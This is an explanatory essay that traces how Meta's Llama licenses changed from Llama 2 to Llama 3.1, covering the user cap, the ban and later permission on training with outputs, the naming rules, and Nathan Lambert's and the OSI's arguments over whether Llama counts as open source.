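# Nathan Lambert on Meta's Llama licenses, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

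## Llama 2 in July 2023: a user cap and a ban on training other models

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it a fragment at a time. Meta released the first of them in February 2023. It let people download the models under licenses that it wrote itself and changed with each new version, whereas OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models on their own computers and sold access to them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, commented on these licenses as they appeared, starting with Llama 2 in July 2023. His comments are informal and some are hasty, and he occasionally misread the terms, but they are a useful record of how someone in the field interpreted the licenses.

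People who download a model get its weights, the numbers set during training that turn an input text into an output. Llama 2 came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Anyone with the weights and a strong enough computer can run the model without contacting its maker, and can train it further on new data ("fine-tuning") to suit a particular job. The hosts of the podcast Latent Space said in *Llama 2* that this matters partly because some businesses, hospitals and government bodies cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. A model whose weights are available for download is called an open-weight model, whatever the terms of its license. In the license, the developer grants permission to use the weights and attaches conditions. Because the weights run on other people's machines, the developer has few technical means of enforcing those conditions.

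Meta offered the first version, then spelled LLaMA, for research only and ruled out commercial use. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, recounted this history on the same podcast. Models that other people built on LLaMA, such as the chatbot Vicuna, came with the same warning. The weights leaked within days. Somebody proposed adding a BitTorrent download link to Meta's own page for the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Meta left the proposal up, which Willison took as tacit approval. By the spring of 2023, many people had the weights but no permission to use them commercially.

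Lambert was then at Hugging Face, which runs a main website for sharing models. He had joined in May 2022 after a doctorate at Berkeley, as he recalled in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, and he led work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, where he worked on the Olmo models. He left in June 2026, according to AI Engineer, and has since started a nonprofit, Trillium Labs, whose work he described in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026).

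Lambert was well informed about Llama 2 when he wrote about it in 2023, but not quite disinterested, because he worked at Hugging Face. The company was helping Meta distribute the model, which got him an early look at the research paper, and his colleagues had worked through the weekend so that Hugging Face's software would support the model on its first day. Hugging Face also hoped to earn money by helping businesses use models like this one. Lambert told Latent Space that license questions had been "a constant discussion for the last six months", both inside the company and with customers.

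### Section 2: the user cap

With Llama 2, Meta allowed commercial use for the first time. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gave anyone who accepted its terms a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the "Llama Materials", meaning the model, its code and its documentation. Users had to pass on a copy of the agreement with the model, keep a copyright notice, obey the law, and avoid a list of prohibited uses. Two other conditions had more to do with competition: the user cap in Section 2, a special rule for very large companies, and the output-training ban in Section 1.b.v, which prohibited everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other language models.

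A company must request a separate license from Meta if everything that it and its affiliates offer, including products with no AI in them, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Meta released the version in question. Meta may grant or refuse the license "in its sole discretion", and the company has no rights under the agreement until Meta grants it. Meta did not define "monthly active users", so it is unclear whether a person who uses two of a company's apps counts once or twice.

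Meta (2023) gave Llama 2's release date as 18 July 2023, so only user numbers from June 2023 count toward the user cap. Willison pointed out on the podcast that a company that reached 700 million users the week after the release could still use the model.

A hypothetical firm with 650 million users in June 2023 may use Llama 2 without Meta's permission, even as it grows. If it has 720 million users by March 2024, however, it needs permission to use Llama 3, which came out in April 2024 and whose license counts users in the month before that release. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* also ties the count to the model's release date, as does the license for Llama 3.2. A firm that had 720 million users in June 2023 still needs Meta's permission for Llama 2, even if it has since shrunk to 100 million.

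The license makes one exception to the cap in section 2. Section 1.b.ii exempts a company that receives Llama 2 from another licensee "as part of an integrated end user product." A company over the cap could buy finished software that contains Llama 2 without asking Meta for permission, but it would have to ask before building its own product on the weights.

The blog Daring Fireball, in *Facebook Releases Llama 2 Under an 'Open for Everyone Other Than Really Large Rivals' License* (2023), called the user cap "oddly specific". Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, a report for Fortune, discussed which companies Meta likely had in mind. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier that year, a market research firm expected TikTok to have 834 million during 2023, and the Chinese app WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. Rajesh Kandaswamy,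 an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told her the clause looked like a way to keep Meta's big competitors from profiting from its work. Meta declined to comment.

The date is the best evidence for that reading. A rule against large companies in general would presumably also cover companies that became large later. Under this one, every firm could work out on the day of release whether it needed permission, and later growth would never change the answer. Meta had in effect listed the companies that were already large without naming them, and swyx, one of the podcast's hosts, remarked that it might as well have given the names.

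### Lambert on the cap: from "asterisk" to "so petty"

Lambert's first post, *Llama 2* on Interconnects, came out with the model. It is long, enthusiastic, hastily written and almost entirely technical. The license gets one item in a summary list and a paragraph near the end. In the list, he wrote that the model was available for commercial use "unless your product has >= 700 million monthly active users". This is imprecise. The cap applies only above 700 million, though that difference hardly matters. More importantly, it covers a company's products taken together, not just the product that contains Llama. He also left out the date attached to the cap. Further down, however, he quoted section 2 in full, introducing it as the "one asterisk" on the commercial licensing.

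Lambert also spoke to Fortune, which published Robison's report on the evening of the release. He told her that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system", but that it was a far more open release of a leading language model than the field had seen in the last few years. For that reason, he thought it was one of the biggest moments of the year in AI. He guessed that Meta had done "some competitive research" and wanted a little control over who used the model and what for.

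He seemed relaxed about the practical effect. He said it would be "extremely exciting" to see machine learning products grow so large that the license became a serious constraint, and noted that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. This is a fair point about start-ups, but it doesn't apply to the companies Robison had listed, whose social networks and messaging apps already put them over the cap. Snapchat, for example, would have needed Meta's permission to offer Llama 2 to even a small number of users.

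Lambert's Interconnects post originally had "open source" in its title. In software, the phrase has a settled meaning, roughly code that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose, and a model that some companies need permission to use does not obviously fit. On 19 July, Lambert removed the phrase from the title and added a note saying that Llama 2 was technically not open source, since its "development and use" were "not fully available to the entire public". He preferred "open release" or "open innovation", and said the model was still useful to the open-source community.

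In the reason he gave, "use" refers to the license, and "development" refers to how Meta made the model, particularly its training data, which Meta described only as coming from publicly available sources. A more generous license would have addressed only the restrictions on use. Lambert did not separate the two issues in July 2023, and the correction did little to change his wording in the rest of the post, which still describes Llama 2 as "a huge leap forward for open-source".

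In *Llama 2 follow-up*, published on Interconnects a few days later, Lambert explained the change of title again and mentioned the cap in a list of other things to watch. This time he called the license "so funny" and "so petty". He thought the model could have done a lot for Apple, but that Apple and Meta could not be friends even if they tried.

In the same passage Lambert summarized the cap again, writing that a company "cannot use the model commercially" if it had over 700 million active users when Llama 2 came out. This time he got the date right but misstated the consequence in two ways. He made the clause sound harsher than it is, because Section 2 lets a large company ask Meta for permission, which Meta can grant. He also made it sound too mild, because a company without Meta's consent is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights under this Agreement". Those rights include copying,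 modifying and using the weights, so a researcher at such a company would need Meta's permission even to run Llama 2 for an unpublished experiment. The word "commercially" may have come from Section 2's heading, "Additional Commercial Terms".

The license was stricter than Lambert had said, but his slip mattered only to the few readers who worked for a company of that size.

### Section 1.b.v: the output-training ban

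The other clause applied to licensees of any size. They could not use the Llama Materials, or "any output or results" of them, "to improve any other large language model" except Llama 2 and models derived from it.

The ban restricted distillation, in which a developer trains one model on text generated by another, usually stronger, model. This is much cheaper than paying people to write the same examples. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, although OpenAI's terms forbade customers to train competing models, and Willison took Meta's clause as protection against the same practice. Under the ban, a laboratory could not use the largest Llama 2 to generate practice questions and answers for its own model, but it could do so for a smaller Llama 2. Lambert noted in the Interconnects follow-up that Meta itself had trained the smaller chat versions on data from the largest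 one.

Neither of Lambert's two posts discusses this clause, which is surprising because it was far more relevant to his own work than the 700-million-user cap. Many researchers generate training data with models. He did discuss the clause on Latent Space just after the release, when a host raised it. "These clauses are kind of bogus," he said, and he and his colleagues at Hugging Face talked about them a lot.

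He had a legal reason and a practical one. He argued that such clauses have the same legal standing as websites' terms of service, which were "being walked back". He named no case, and the comparison is not exact, because Meta's ban was part of the license to the weights themselves. Under section 6, Meta could end the license of anyone who broke the ban, who then had to delete the model.

Lambert's stronger reason was practical. He argued that nobody could say what counts as using one language model to train another. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, then train the second on the grades. The first model has plainly helped to improve the second, even though the second may not have been trained on any sentence the first wrote. A developer might also generate prompts with one model and rewrite them before use, and it is unclear how much rewriting it would take before they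 stopped being "output". Lambert said it was "so ridiculous to even think of trying to enforce these clauses", and he was surprised to see one in Meta's license. Swyx added that Meta's own paper relied on other companies' models for some of its evaluations, which a strict reading of such clauses might not allow.

Willison objected to a different term. "Who gets to decide what a large language model is?" he asked, and would the ban cover a new design invented six months later? He found the wording "frustratingly vague", and Meta did leave "large language model" undefined in the agreement, though it defined "Documentation" and "Licensee". He also remembered the clause as narrower than it was. He spoke of training a "competing" model, which is closer to OpenAI's terms as he described them. Meta wrote "improve" instead of "train" and "any other" instead of "competing", so on its face the ban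 covered even a noncompeting model that a university used for teaching.

Lambert was probably right that Meta could not police the ban on training other models. Someone who runs Llama 2 on a private computer leaves no record with Meta, and text carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it. The clause may still have had an effect. Companies with lawyers tend to obey, or at least worry about, terms that are unlikely to be enforced, and Lambert's remark about six months of license questions from Hugging Face's customers suggests that many did worry. The ban would have held back only careful users, since anyone willing to ignore it could do so at little risk. Meta kept it for one more generation and dropped it with Llama 3.1, in July 2024.

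## Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2024: naming rules and permission to train on outputs

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The license kept Llama 2's user cap and its ban on using outputs to train other models, but section 1.b.i changed. Under the Llama 2 license, people who passed the model on only had to include a copy of the agreement and a copyright notice. The Llama 3 license also required them to give public credit.

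### The display and naming rules

Under the display rule, anyone who distributes Llama 3, a derivative of it, or "a product or service that uses any of them" must prominently show the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". The words can appear on a website, in a user interface, in a blog post, on an about page or in the product's documentation. Under the naming rule, anyone who uses the Llama Materials to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and then releases that model must begin its name with "Llama 3". If the developers of Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot, had built it on Llama 3, they would have had to call it something like "Llama 3 Vicuna".

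Readers of Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* learned of both requirements in a short passage that otherwise described the license as permissive.

The naming rule covered fewer models than its wording suggests, because the license still banned developers from using Llama 3's outputs to train a separate language model under any name. The rule could apply only to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 itself and to other kinds of AI models, such as a small program that sorts documents by topic.

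Meta also added a trademark term, section 5.a, which licensed the mark "Llama 3" to developers only so that they could follow the naming rule. Meta kept all the goodwill (the commercial value of a familiar name) that their use of the mark creates, so a developer who makes a fine-tuned model popular builds Meta's brand.

In Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), published on release day, Lambert wrote that the license was mostly the same as before but looked in some ways like an "attempted ecosystem takeover". He argued that hosting all the models on Hugging Face, perhaps a competitor of Meta's, would not matter if they all had names like "Llama-3-tulu-3-70B". He made up that name, but Tulu was a real line of fine-tuned models from Ai2, where he worked by then, so the example showed his own team's work released under Meta's brand. He did not mention the trademark term.

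Under section 5.b, developers own the modifications they make, and the naming rule gives Meta no say over what they build, so "takeover" is a little strong. Meta does get the first word of the name, which is valuable because people see it in download lists, rankings and citations.

Lambert expected "only organizations to care particularly" about the rules, as with ChatGPT's terms of service, and he thought the terms were too onerous to win over individuals. He also predicted that people would be upset about the output-training ban, which he summarized as a rule that Llama outputs could improve only Llama models. The license was slightly stricter than his summary. It exempted only Llama 3 and its derivatives, so a developer could not use Llama 3's answers to improve Llama 2.

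### What Meta changed in Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July 2024, with a revised license and a much larger model of 405 billion weights. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who drafts software licenses, marked up the new license against the old one in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* and found few differences. The largest was the removal of section 1.b.v, the ban on training on outputs.

Meta partly offset that deletion by extending the naming rule to developers who use "any outputs or results of the Llama Materials" to train a model. It also shortened the required prefix from "Llama 3" to "Llama" and changed the notice under the display rule to "Built with Llama". Mitchell guessed that Meta had dropped its own name throughout so that the brand would suggest a community more than a vendor.

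He also wrote that Meta had "tightened up the language" about what triggers the branding duties. This is right for the display rule, which applied to a product that "uses" the model under the Llama 3 license and applies to one that "contains" it under the Llama 3.1 license. A shop whose website sends customers' questions to a copy of Llama on a cloud provider's computers clearly uses Llama, but it is less clear that the website contains it. Meta seems to take the broader view, since its later guide to the licenses, *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, described the duty as covering any product "built on" Llama. The naming rule, by contrast, became broader and covered models that it had not clearly covered before.

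| Clause | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (April 2024) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User cap | Companies above 700 million monthly users must ask Meta | Same | Same |
| Output-training ban | No use of the model or its outputs to improve other large language models | Same | Removed |
| Display rule | None | "Built with Meta Llama 3" for products that use the model | "Built with Llama" for products that contain the model |
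| Naming rule | None | "Llama 3" first in the name of a released model made with Llama Materials | "Llama" first in the name of a released model made with Llama Materials or outputs |

### One set of answers under three licenses

Suppose a small company writes 100,000 questions, has Llama answer them, and trains its own language model, Heron, on the answers. Heron has a different design from Llama and shares none of its weights. Only the company's staff use Heron for the first year, and then the company decides to release it.

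With Llama 2, the company breaks the license as soon as it trains Heron. The ban covers any improvement of another large language model, so it applies even though the company uses Heron only internally. Meta could end the license, and the termination clause would then require the company to delete its copy of Llama 2, but not Heron. Meta could still try to sue for breach.

The result with Llama 3 is the same. The company would still be in breach if it released the model as "Llama 3 Heron", because the naming rule adds a requirement without lifting the ban.

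Under the Llama 3.1 license, the company may train Heron and use it internally indefinitely without a notice or a name change. The naming rule applies only to a model that is "distributed or made available". If the company releases the weights, it must call the model "Llama Heron" or something similar. Meta set no minimum share of Llama text, so the rule would still apply if Llama had written 100 of the answers and people had written the rest.

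Meta gives nearly the same example in its guide, where a developer who trains a new model on a dataset generated with the 405-billion-weight model has to name it "Llama Xxxx". Meta also explains there that the developer need not display "Built with Llama", because a model trained this way might not contain any Llama. Readers of the license alone have to infer this exemption.

The answer would be less certain if the company kept Heron's weights private and let the public chat with the model on a website. Meta mentions only distribution at this point in the guide, but "made available" in the license probably covers a public chat page too.

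Meta changed the terms only for Llama 3.1 and later models, so a company that had generated its answers with Llama 3 in May 2024 would have to generate them again with a newer model. In its guide, Meta still says that Llama 2 and Llama 3 outputs can't be used to train any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". That is broader than either license. Both mention only large language models, so a developer could have used Llama 2's answers to train a spam filter.

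### Why Meta lifted the ban

Meta announced in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) that developers could now use the model's outputs to improve other models. It hoped this would encourage work on synthetic data (model outputs used as training data) and on distillation, and it listed both among the intended uses on the model's download page, *Llama 3.1 8B*. Meta did not explain in the announcement why it had forbidden these uses three months earlier.

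Meta may have changed the rule because of the new model's size. It acknowledged that the average developer would find a model with 405 billion weights challenging to use. For many of them, the best use of such a model is to train a smaller one on its outputs, as Meta had done with its smaller versions. Under the old license, that smaller model would have had to be a Llama 3.

Lambert gave a different account on the same day, in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*. He argued that the Llama 3 terms "did not make sense" because Meta wanted to spread the Llama name, yet it had "kneecapped" synthetic data, one of the main ways the name could have spread, by telling laboratories not to train models on Llama's answers.

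This is a good argument if both clauses were meant for branding, but the ban may have had another purpose. Willison had taken it as protection against rivals, and a company can reasonably want both protection and publicity, even though the two conflict. On that reading, the Llama 3 license was a compromise between the two aims, and with Llama 3.1 Meta gave up most of the protection for more publicity.

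Meta probably gave up little by allowing training on outputs. Willison welcomed the change in *Introducing Llama 3.1* and wrote that researchers had "mostly been ignoring this restriction". If so, Lambert was right in April about individuals, but may have been too optimistic about how much organizations cared.

Lambert thought that Meta had weakened the license "likely due to community pushback". People had complained, including Lambert, but he offered no evidence from inside Meta. Pushback could explain why Meta dropped the ban on training other models on Llama's outputs, but not why it extended the naming rule, which people had also complained about. A Hugging Face user, Araki, recalled in *llama3.1 license restrictions* that the branding clause had been "a hot discussion" when Llama 3 came out, and protested that it was still there. If Meta had merely been giving way to its critics, it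 would probably have softened the naming rule too.

### "Absorb all of the work"

Lambert's main objection to the new terms was that Meta was trying to "absorb all of the work" of the open-model community into its brand. He joked that Meta might as well rename its own chatbot site llama.ai. The models were good enough to make this absorption realistic. He expected that most laboratories would find it much cheaper to generate training data with the 405-billion-weight model than to buy answers from a commercial service, and that academics would mostly start from the two smaller models. The models released by both groups would carry the Llama name.

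Extending the naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs goes further than the original rule. A fine-tuned Llama is mostly Meta's work, so the name gives users accurate information. But Heron is mostly the work of the company that trained it, and a user who saw "Llama Heron" would reasonably but wrongly take it for a version of Llama. The rule would also stop working if a second developer required its own name to come first, because nobody could then release a model trained on outputs from both.

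Araki gave a related example, in which a developer fine-tunes Llama 3.1 just to correct the grammar in human-written texts. Any model then trained on the corrected texts would have to carry the Llama name, even though people had written nearly all of the content. The license's wording does seem to require this. Araki also suggested that a person who had Llama write a video description would have to label the whole video "Built with Llama", but conceded that this might be wrong. It most likely is, because the display rule covers products that contain the Llama Materials, which Meta defined as the model and its documentation.

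It is unclear how much of this Meta could enforce. Lambert compared the terms to the "legal purgatory" around OpenAI's ban on training with its outputs. Many companies had trained on them anyway, he wrote, community norms had come to accept it, and only ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had faced any judgement. "Will Meta be as gracious with its license terms?" he asked. He expected that most companies releasing models would comply, since the name was not worth a legal risk, and that individuals would take the change as permission to train on whatever they liked.

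Later legal work supports his doubts. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, reported that no developer had yet gone to court for damages or an injunction over such terms. The only sanctions they knew of were account suspensions. They argued that copyright probably does not protect most model outputs and may not protect weights either, which leaves a license with little legal basis. A contract might still bind the people who accepted it, but no one else. If the company in the example posted its 100,000 answers online, a stranger could train a model on them without having agreed to the license.

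Meta is less able than OpenAI to enforce its terms in one respect, because it has no account to suspend when people run Llama on their own machines. But it can read what developers publish. If a laboratory reports in a paper that it trained a model on Llama outputs, and leaves "Llama" out of the model's name, it has documented its own breach. Laboratories that keep their training data secret are hard to catch, so the naming rule is easiest to enforce against the developers who are most open about their methods.

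Some of those developers have avoided Llama. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models whose makers publish the whole training process and release the results under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. They rule out training data made with Llama because of the naming rule and the user cap, and they also rule out data made with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

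Liu and colleagues wanted to use FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages. Its makers had used Llama 3 to grade sample pages and had trained a filter on the grades. Although Llama had written none of the text in the collection, Liu and colleagues worried that the Llama 3 license might apply to their models. They had Qwen3-32B, an Apache-licensed model, grade the same 450,000 pages. They then trained a new filter and ran it over 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 processors about a day and a half. Lambert had expected careful organizations to accept the Llama name rather than avoid it as this group did. For anyone who wanted to avoid license restrictions altogether, he recommended Nvidia's Nemotron 340B as the best source of synthetic data at the time.

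### Where Lambert's summary departs from the license

Near the end of the July post, Lambert listed the remaining terms. He again mistakenly wrote that companies above the user cap "cannot use the model". He also wrote that any derivative artifact, "including models and datasets", must come with the Llama 3.1 license. He asked how Meta could let users own their outputs and then restrict what they name a dataset.

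The naming rule mentions only an "AI model", so the company in the example could publish its 100,000 answers under any title. The rule would matter only if someone later trained a model on them and released it.

Lambert's claim that datasets must carry the license is harder to judge. Meta requires a copy of the agreement to accompany the Llama Materials and "any derivative works thereof", but it did not define a derivative work. If a collection of answers counts as a derivative work, Lambert is right. The drafting suggests that it doesn't, because Meta listed "outputs or results" separately from the Llama Materials in the naming rule, which would have been unnecessary if the materials and their derivatives already included them. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright in outputs also support this reading, since "derivative work" is a copyright term. In its guide, Meta does not say what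 someone who publishes only a dataset must do.

Lambert's point about ownership also depends on whether outputs are derivative works. Meta stated in the license that users own the derivative works and modifications they make, but did not state that they own their outputs. The ownership sentence covers outputs only if they are derivative works, in which case the duty to pass on the license also applies to them.

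His other doubtful claim was that naming and derivative licensing were a "non-factor" for most companies that build on open models, because they never release a model of their own. A reader objected in the comments that such companies would still have to display "Built with Llama" on a website or in a user interface. Lambert agreed in his reply on Interconnects, calling the objection "a strong rebuke to my point there" and adding that many people had been making the same claim he had.

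The reader was right about any company that puts Llama in something it offers to customers. Meta expects the notice to be easy to find, so it can go in the first few sentences of an about page but not in a footnote on the last page of a four-page article. A bank that runs a fine-tuned Llama only for its own staff has probably not distributed it or made it available, so Lambert's original remark still holds for companies like that.

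## Whether the Llama licenses count as open source

When Lambert removed "open source" from the title of his Llama 2 post in 2023, he did not say what would qualify a model as open source. He worked on that question in four posts during 2024 and changed his mind about part of the answer.

### Lambert's attempts at better names

In *The koan of an open-source LLM* (Interconnects, March 2024), Lambert admitted that he had copied Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source until Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, corrected him. He wrote that people had assumed an open-source language model was one with "every part of the stack accessible and without any usage restrictions". Llama 2 did not meet that definition. The usual substitute, "open LLM", was no better, because it covered both Llama and models whose developers had published everything.

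He proposed three names instead. "Openly Trained Models", like Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, come with their weights, training code and data, and have no usage restrictions. "Permissible Usage Models" come with weights and the code to run them, so people can easily fine-tune and share them. He put Llama in this group, along with Google's Gemma and Mistral's models. He called everything else a "Closed LLM", from GPT-4 to fine-tuned weights with hardly any documentation.

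The middle group mixes very different licenses. Mistral used Apache 2.0, and Lambert called the difference between it and the Llama 2 license "astronomical". After hearing from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, he added a note that Llama's license was "squarely at odds with original open source principles". He proposed marking such differences with tags like those Creative Commons uses to add limits to its common terms, such as "NC" for noncommercial use only. A model license could carry "N.O." for no training on outputs, for example. Llama 2 would have needed that tag and another for the user cap.

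Lambert doubted that any scheme would catch on, so he called the problem a koan, after the riddles of Zen Buddhism. Meta was influential enough to slow or stop the adoption of a definition it disliked, and open models might be unaffordable without rich companies like Meta. He noted that Meta had at least stopped calling Llama open source and now just said "open", but by July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was promoting Llama 3.1 as open-source AI.

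A few weeks after the koan post, Lambert seemed less bothered by the lack of an agreed definition. An article in MIT Technology Review had warned that large technology companies would define open-source AI to suit themselves. He replied in Interconnects' *We disagree on what open-source AI should mean* that long disagreements are normal in projects where many participants want openness for different reasons. He placed Meta among those who want AI to advance quickly, often for profit, and himself and Ai2 among scientists who want to understand the models. A third group wants to spread access and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. At a meeting at Columbia University, he had met some of the people who defined open-source software in the 1990s, and was surprised by how hard they pressed a fourth reason, the freedom to own the technology one depends on.

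He also divided openness into disclosure of details, accessibility (the interfaces and infrastructure people need to use a model) and availability (how the model is distributed). Grok, a model with 314 billion weights that Elon Musk's company xAI had just released with no real documentation, did well only on availability. Lambert did not rate Llama this way, but Llama 3.1 would probably do well on availability and accessibility. Its record on disclosure would probably be mixed, because Meta's paper is more than 90 pages long but has very little about the training data.

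### Open-washing and freeware

Lambert had two separate objections to calling Llama 3.1 open source, the first of which concerned its training data. In his July post on Interconnects, he wrote that Meta again described the data only as "publicly available", while the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data, was advertising Llama 3.1 as a major partnership. Lambert concluded that the release met none of the proposed definitions of open-source AI, "failing on the common step, data". The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.1* entry also reports finding no documentation of the data for either the base model or the chat version, and notes that Meta published code for running the model but not for training it.

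This was the basis for his charge of "open-washing", which means claiming the reputation of open source for something that lacks the substance. He called it an "industry standard", so he was not singling Meta out. His complaint at this point in the post was mostly about data. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, uses the term slightly differently, for companies that call their systems open source "even though their licenses contain restrictions" contrary to open-source principles.

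His second objection was to the license. He wrote that to be "truly open-source", Llama would probably need to drop its restrictions on types of use as well as disclose more about its data. He called the Llama 3.1 license "closer to freeware than open-source". Freeware costs nothing to use, but its owner still controls what people may do with it. Lambert had explained in March that the term "open source" arose partly to mark this difference. The comparison is a little harsh, because freeware usually comes as a finished program that users may not alter, whereas people who accept Meta's license can modify Llama, pass it on and sell products built with it.

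In August, the OSI was drafting a definition of open-source AI. The latest version required developers to disclose enough information about their data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Lambert accepted this compromise in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, although in March he had reserved his most open category for models with published data. He argued that a workable definition cannot require developers to do something that may be illegal. Much of the text on the web is under copyright, some of it contains personal information, and republishing either can bring legal trouble. Only part of Dolma, Ai2's open dataset, was entirely clear of these problems. He also asked what would happen to a model's status if its developers later had to delete personal data to comply with European privacy law.

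Together with the July post, this gives his requirements for an open-source model: downloadable weights, the code, a thorough account of the data and no limits on use. He also thought it reasonable that a fine-tuned model could qualify only if its base model did. Under that rule, a developer who fine-tuned Llama and published every fine-tuning example would still not have an open-source model.

Lambert again had some stake in the question. Ai2 made OLMo, one of the few models that would benefit from a strict definition, and he wrote the August post partly to make sure Ai2's strategy was up to date with the draft. Ai2's head, Ali Farhadi, took the same position on Llama in The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*, saying "We love them" but "they are just not open source".

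### The Open Source Initiative's case

The OSI had reached that verdict in 2023 from the license alone. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it argued that Llama 2 failed two of the ten conditions in its Open Source Definition. The fifth condition forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and the user cap treats some companies differently from everyone else. The sixth forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, and the acceptable use policy, Meta's list of prohibited uses, rules out certain purposes. The OSI said Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

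The OSI argued against the cap, saying that people should be able to decide how to use a technology without having to deal with its maker. It questioned whether a license meant to keep competitors from benefiting could be called open source, but it didn't question Meta's aim itself.

The OSI's objection to use limits is harder to accept, since most people would want some uses of AI forbidden. The OSI replied that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. Linux ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its license never limited what it could be used for. Meta's policy restricted work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which might be very useful. The OSI even objected to the requirement to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust. The Free Software Foundation, an older group that campaigns for users'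 rights over software, rejected the Llama 3.1 license in January 2025 on related grounds. According to Slashdot's *FSF*, it complained that the license gave Meta powers that belong to elected lawmakers.

Lambert seems less attached to this rule. He wrote in the koan post that if people were defining open source for the first time today, the definition would likely look very different. He wants openness for scientific reasons, and scientists who don't know what a model was trained on lack much of what they need to explain it. The OSI's reason is closer to that of the people he met at Columbia, who cared about freedom.

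The difference would have mattered if Meta had met only one of the objections. Publishing all of Llama's training data under the same license would have answered Lambert's first complaint but not the OSI's 2023 case, and switching to Apache 2.0 while keeping the data secret would have done the reverse. When Meta released a different model under Apache 2.0 in 2026, Amanda Brock of the industry group OpenUK praised the license but noted that the training data and code were still missing (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

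The Open Source Initiative (OSI) moved closer to Lambert's position on 28 October 2024, when it published its finished definition of open-source AI. Under the definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The OSI also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The data information includes a description of all the training data, even data that the developer cannot share, with its origin and the methods used to select, label and filter it. The developer must also list any data that is public or available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

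The developer can still withhold the data itself. In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) explains that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the data. Some of its critics thought this too lenient. Even by this standard, Meta's phrase "publicly available" falls far short, but the OSI does not rely on that. It wrote in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that it did not need the new definition to judge Llama 3, which failed the old one.

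Kyle Mitchell, the lawyer who compared the Llama 3 and 3.1 licenses, had a different objection to the definition. He pointed out in *Open Source When We Say So* that it requires "OSI-approved" terms rather than open-source ones. A developer could release the weights, code and data under a new license that let anyone do anything, and the model still wouldn't meet the definition until the OSI approved the license. For software, the OSI had long accepted that a license could be open source without its approval. This is a good objection, but it doesn't support calling Llama open source, because Llama's license restricts use.

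### Meta's case for the label

Meta rejected the OSI's definition. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), adding that earlier definitions did not cover the complexities of current models. Meta preferred to think of openness as a spectrum, according to The Economist, and argued that only a few models met the OSI's test, none of them among the best.

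Zuckerberg argued for open models in an essay released with Llama 3.1. He compared AI to the Unix family of operating systems, which many people had built together. He said open models offered developers privacy, security and lower costs. Meta does not depend on selling access to its models, so it can afford to give them away, and free models weaken competitors that sell access. Zuckerberg also argued that closing models would not keep the technology from China, because they fit on a thumb drive and are fairly easy to steal. He said it would mainly hurt start-ups, universities and small businesses.

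Two days after the release, Joe Spisak, who managed the Llama product team, said in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* that some services fine-tune a model on a customer's data but keep the resulting weights. The customer then has to keep paying to use them, whereas someone who fine-tunes Llama can keep the result. He said Meta benefits too, because outside researchers had published many improvements using PyTorch, Meta's open-source software for building models, and Meta could quickly adopt them. He hoped that people who attacked Llama to find its weaknesses would help in the same way.

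Spisak also explained why Meta lifted the output-training ban. He said the decision took "many meetings with Mark". Meta wanted "maximal adoption", which meant listening to researchers and businesses and removing "artificial barriers" to what they wanted to do. This partly supports Lambert's guess about community pressure, but it fits better with his koan post, where he predicted that Meta would drop the ban. He reasoned that most companies gain by keeping rivals away from their outputs, but that Meta wanted better AI, whoever built it, to produce more content for its services.

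Meta's case is strongest for small companies, which the user cap will almost certainly never affect. If only much weaker models count as open source, the label won't help these companies choose a model.

But the idea of a spectrum is more convincing for data than for the license. Software offers no clear precedent for what a developer should reveal about training data, though it does offer one for the user cap, since a rule that makes large companies ask permission works the same way for weights as for code. Spisak's own standard also counts against the cap and the naming rule, because both are artificial barriers. He did not say why Meta kept them.

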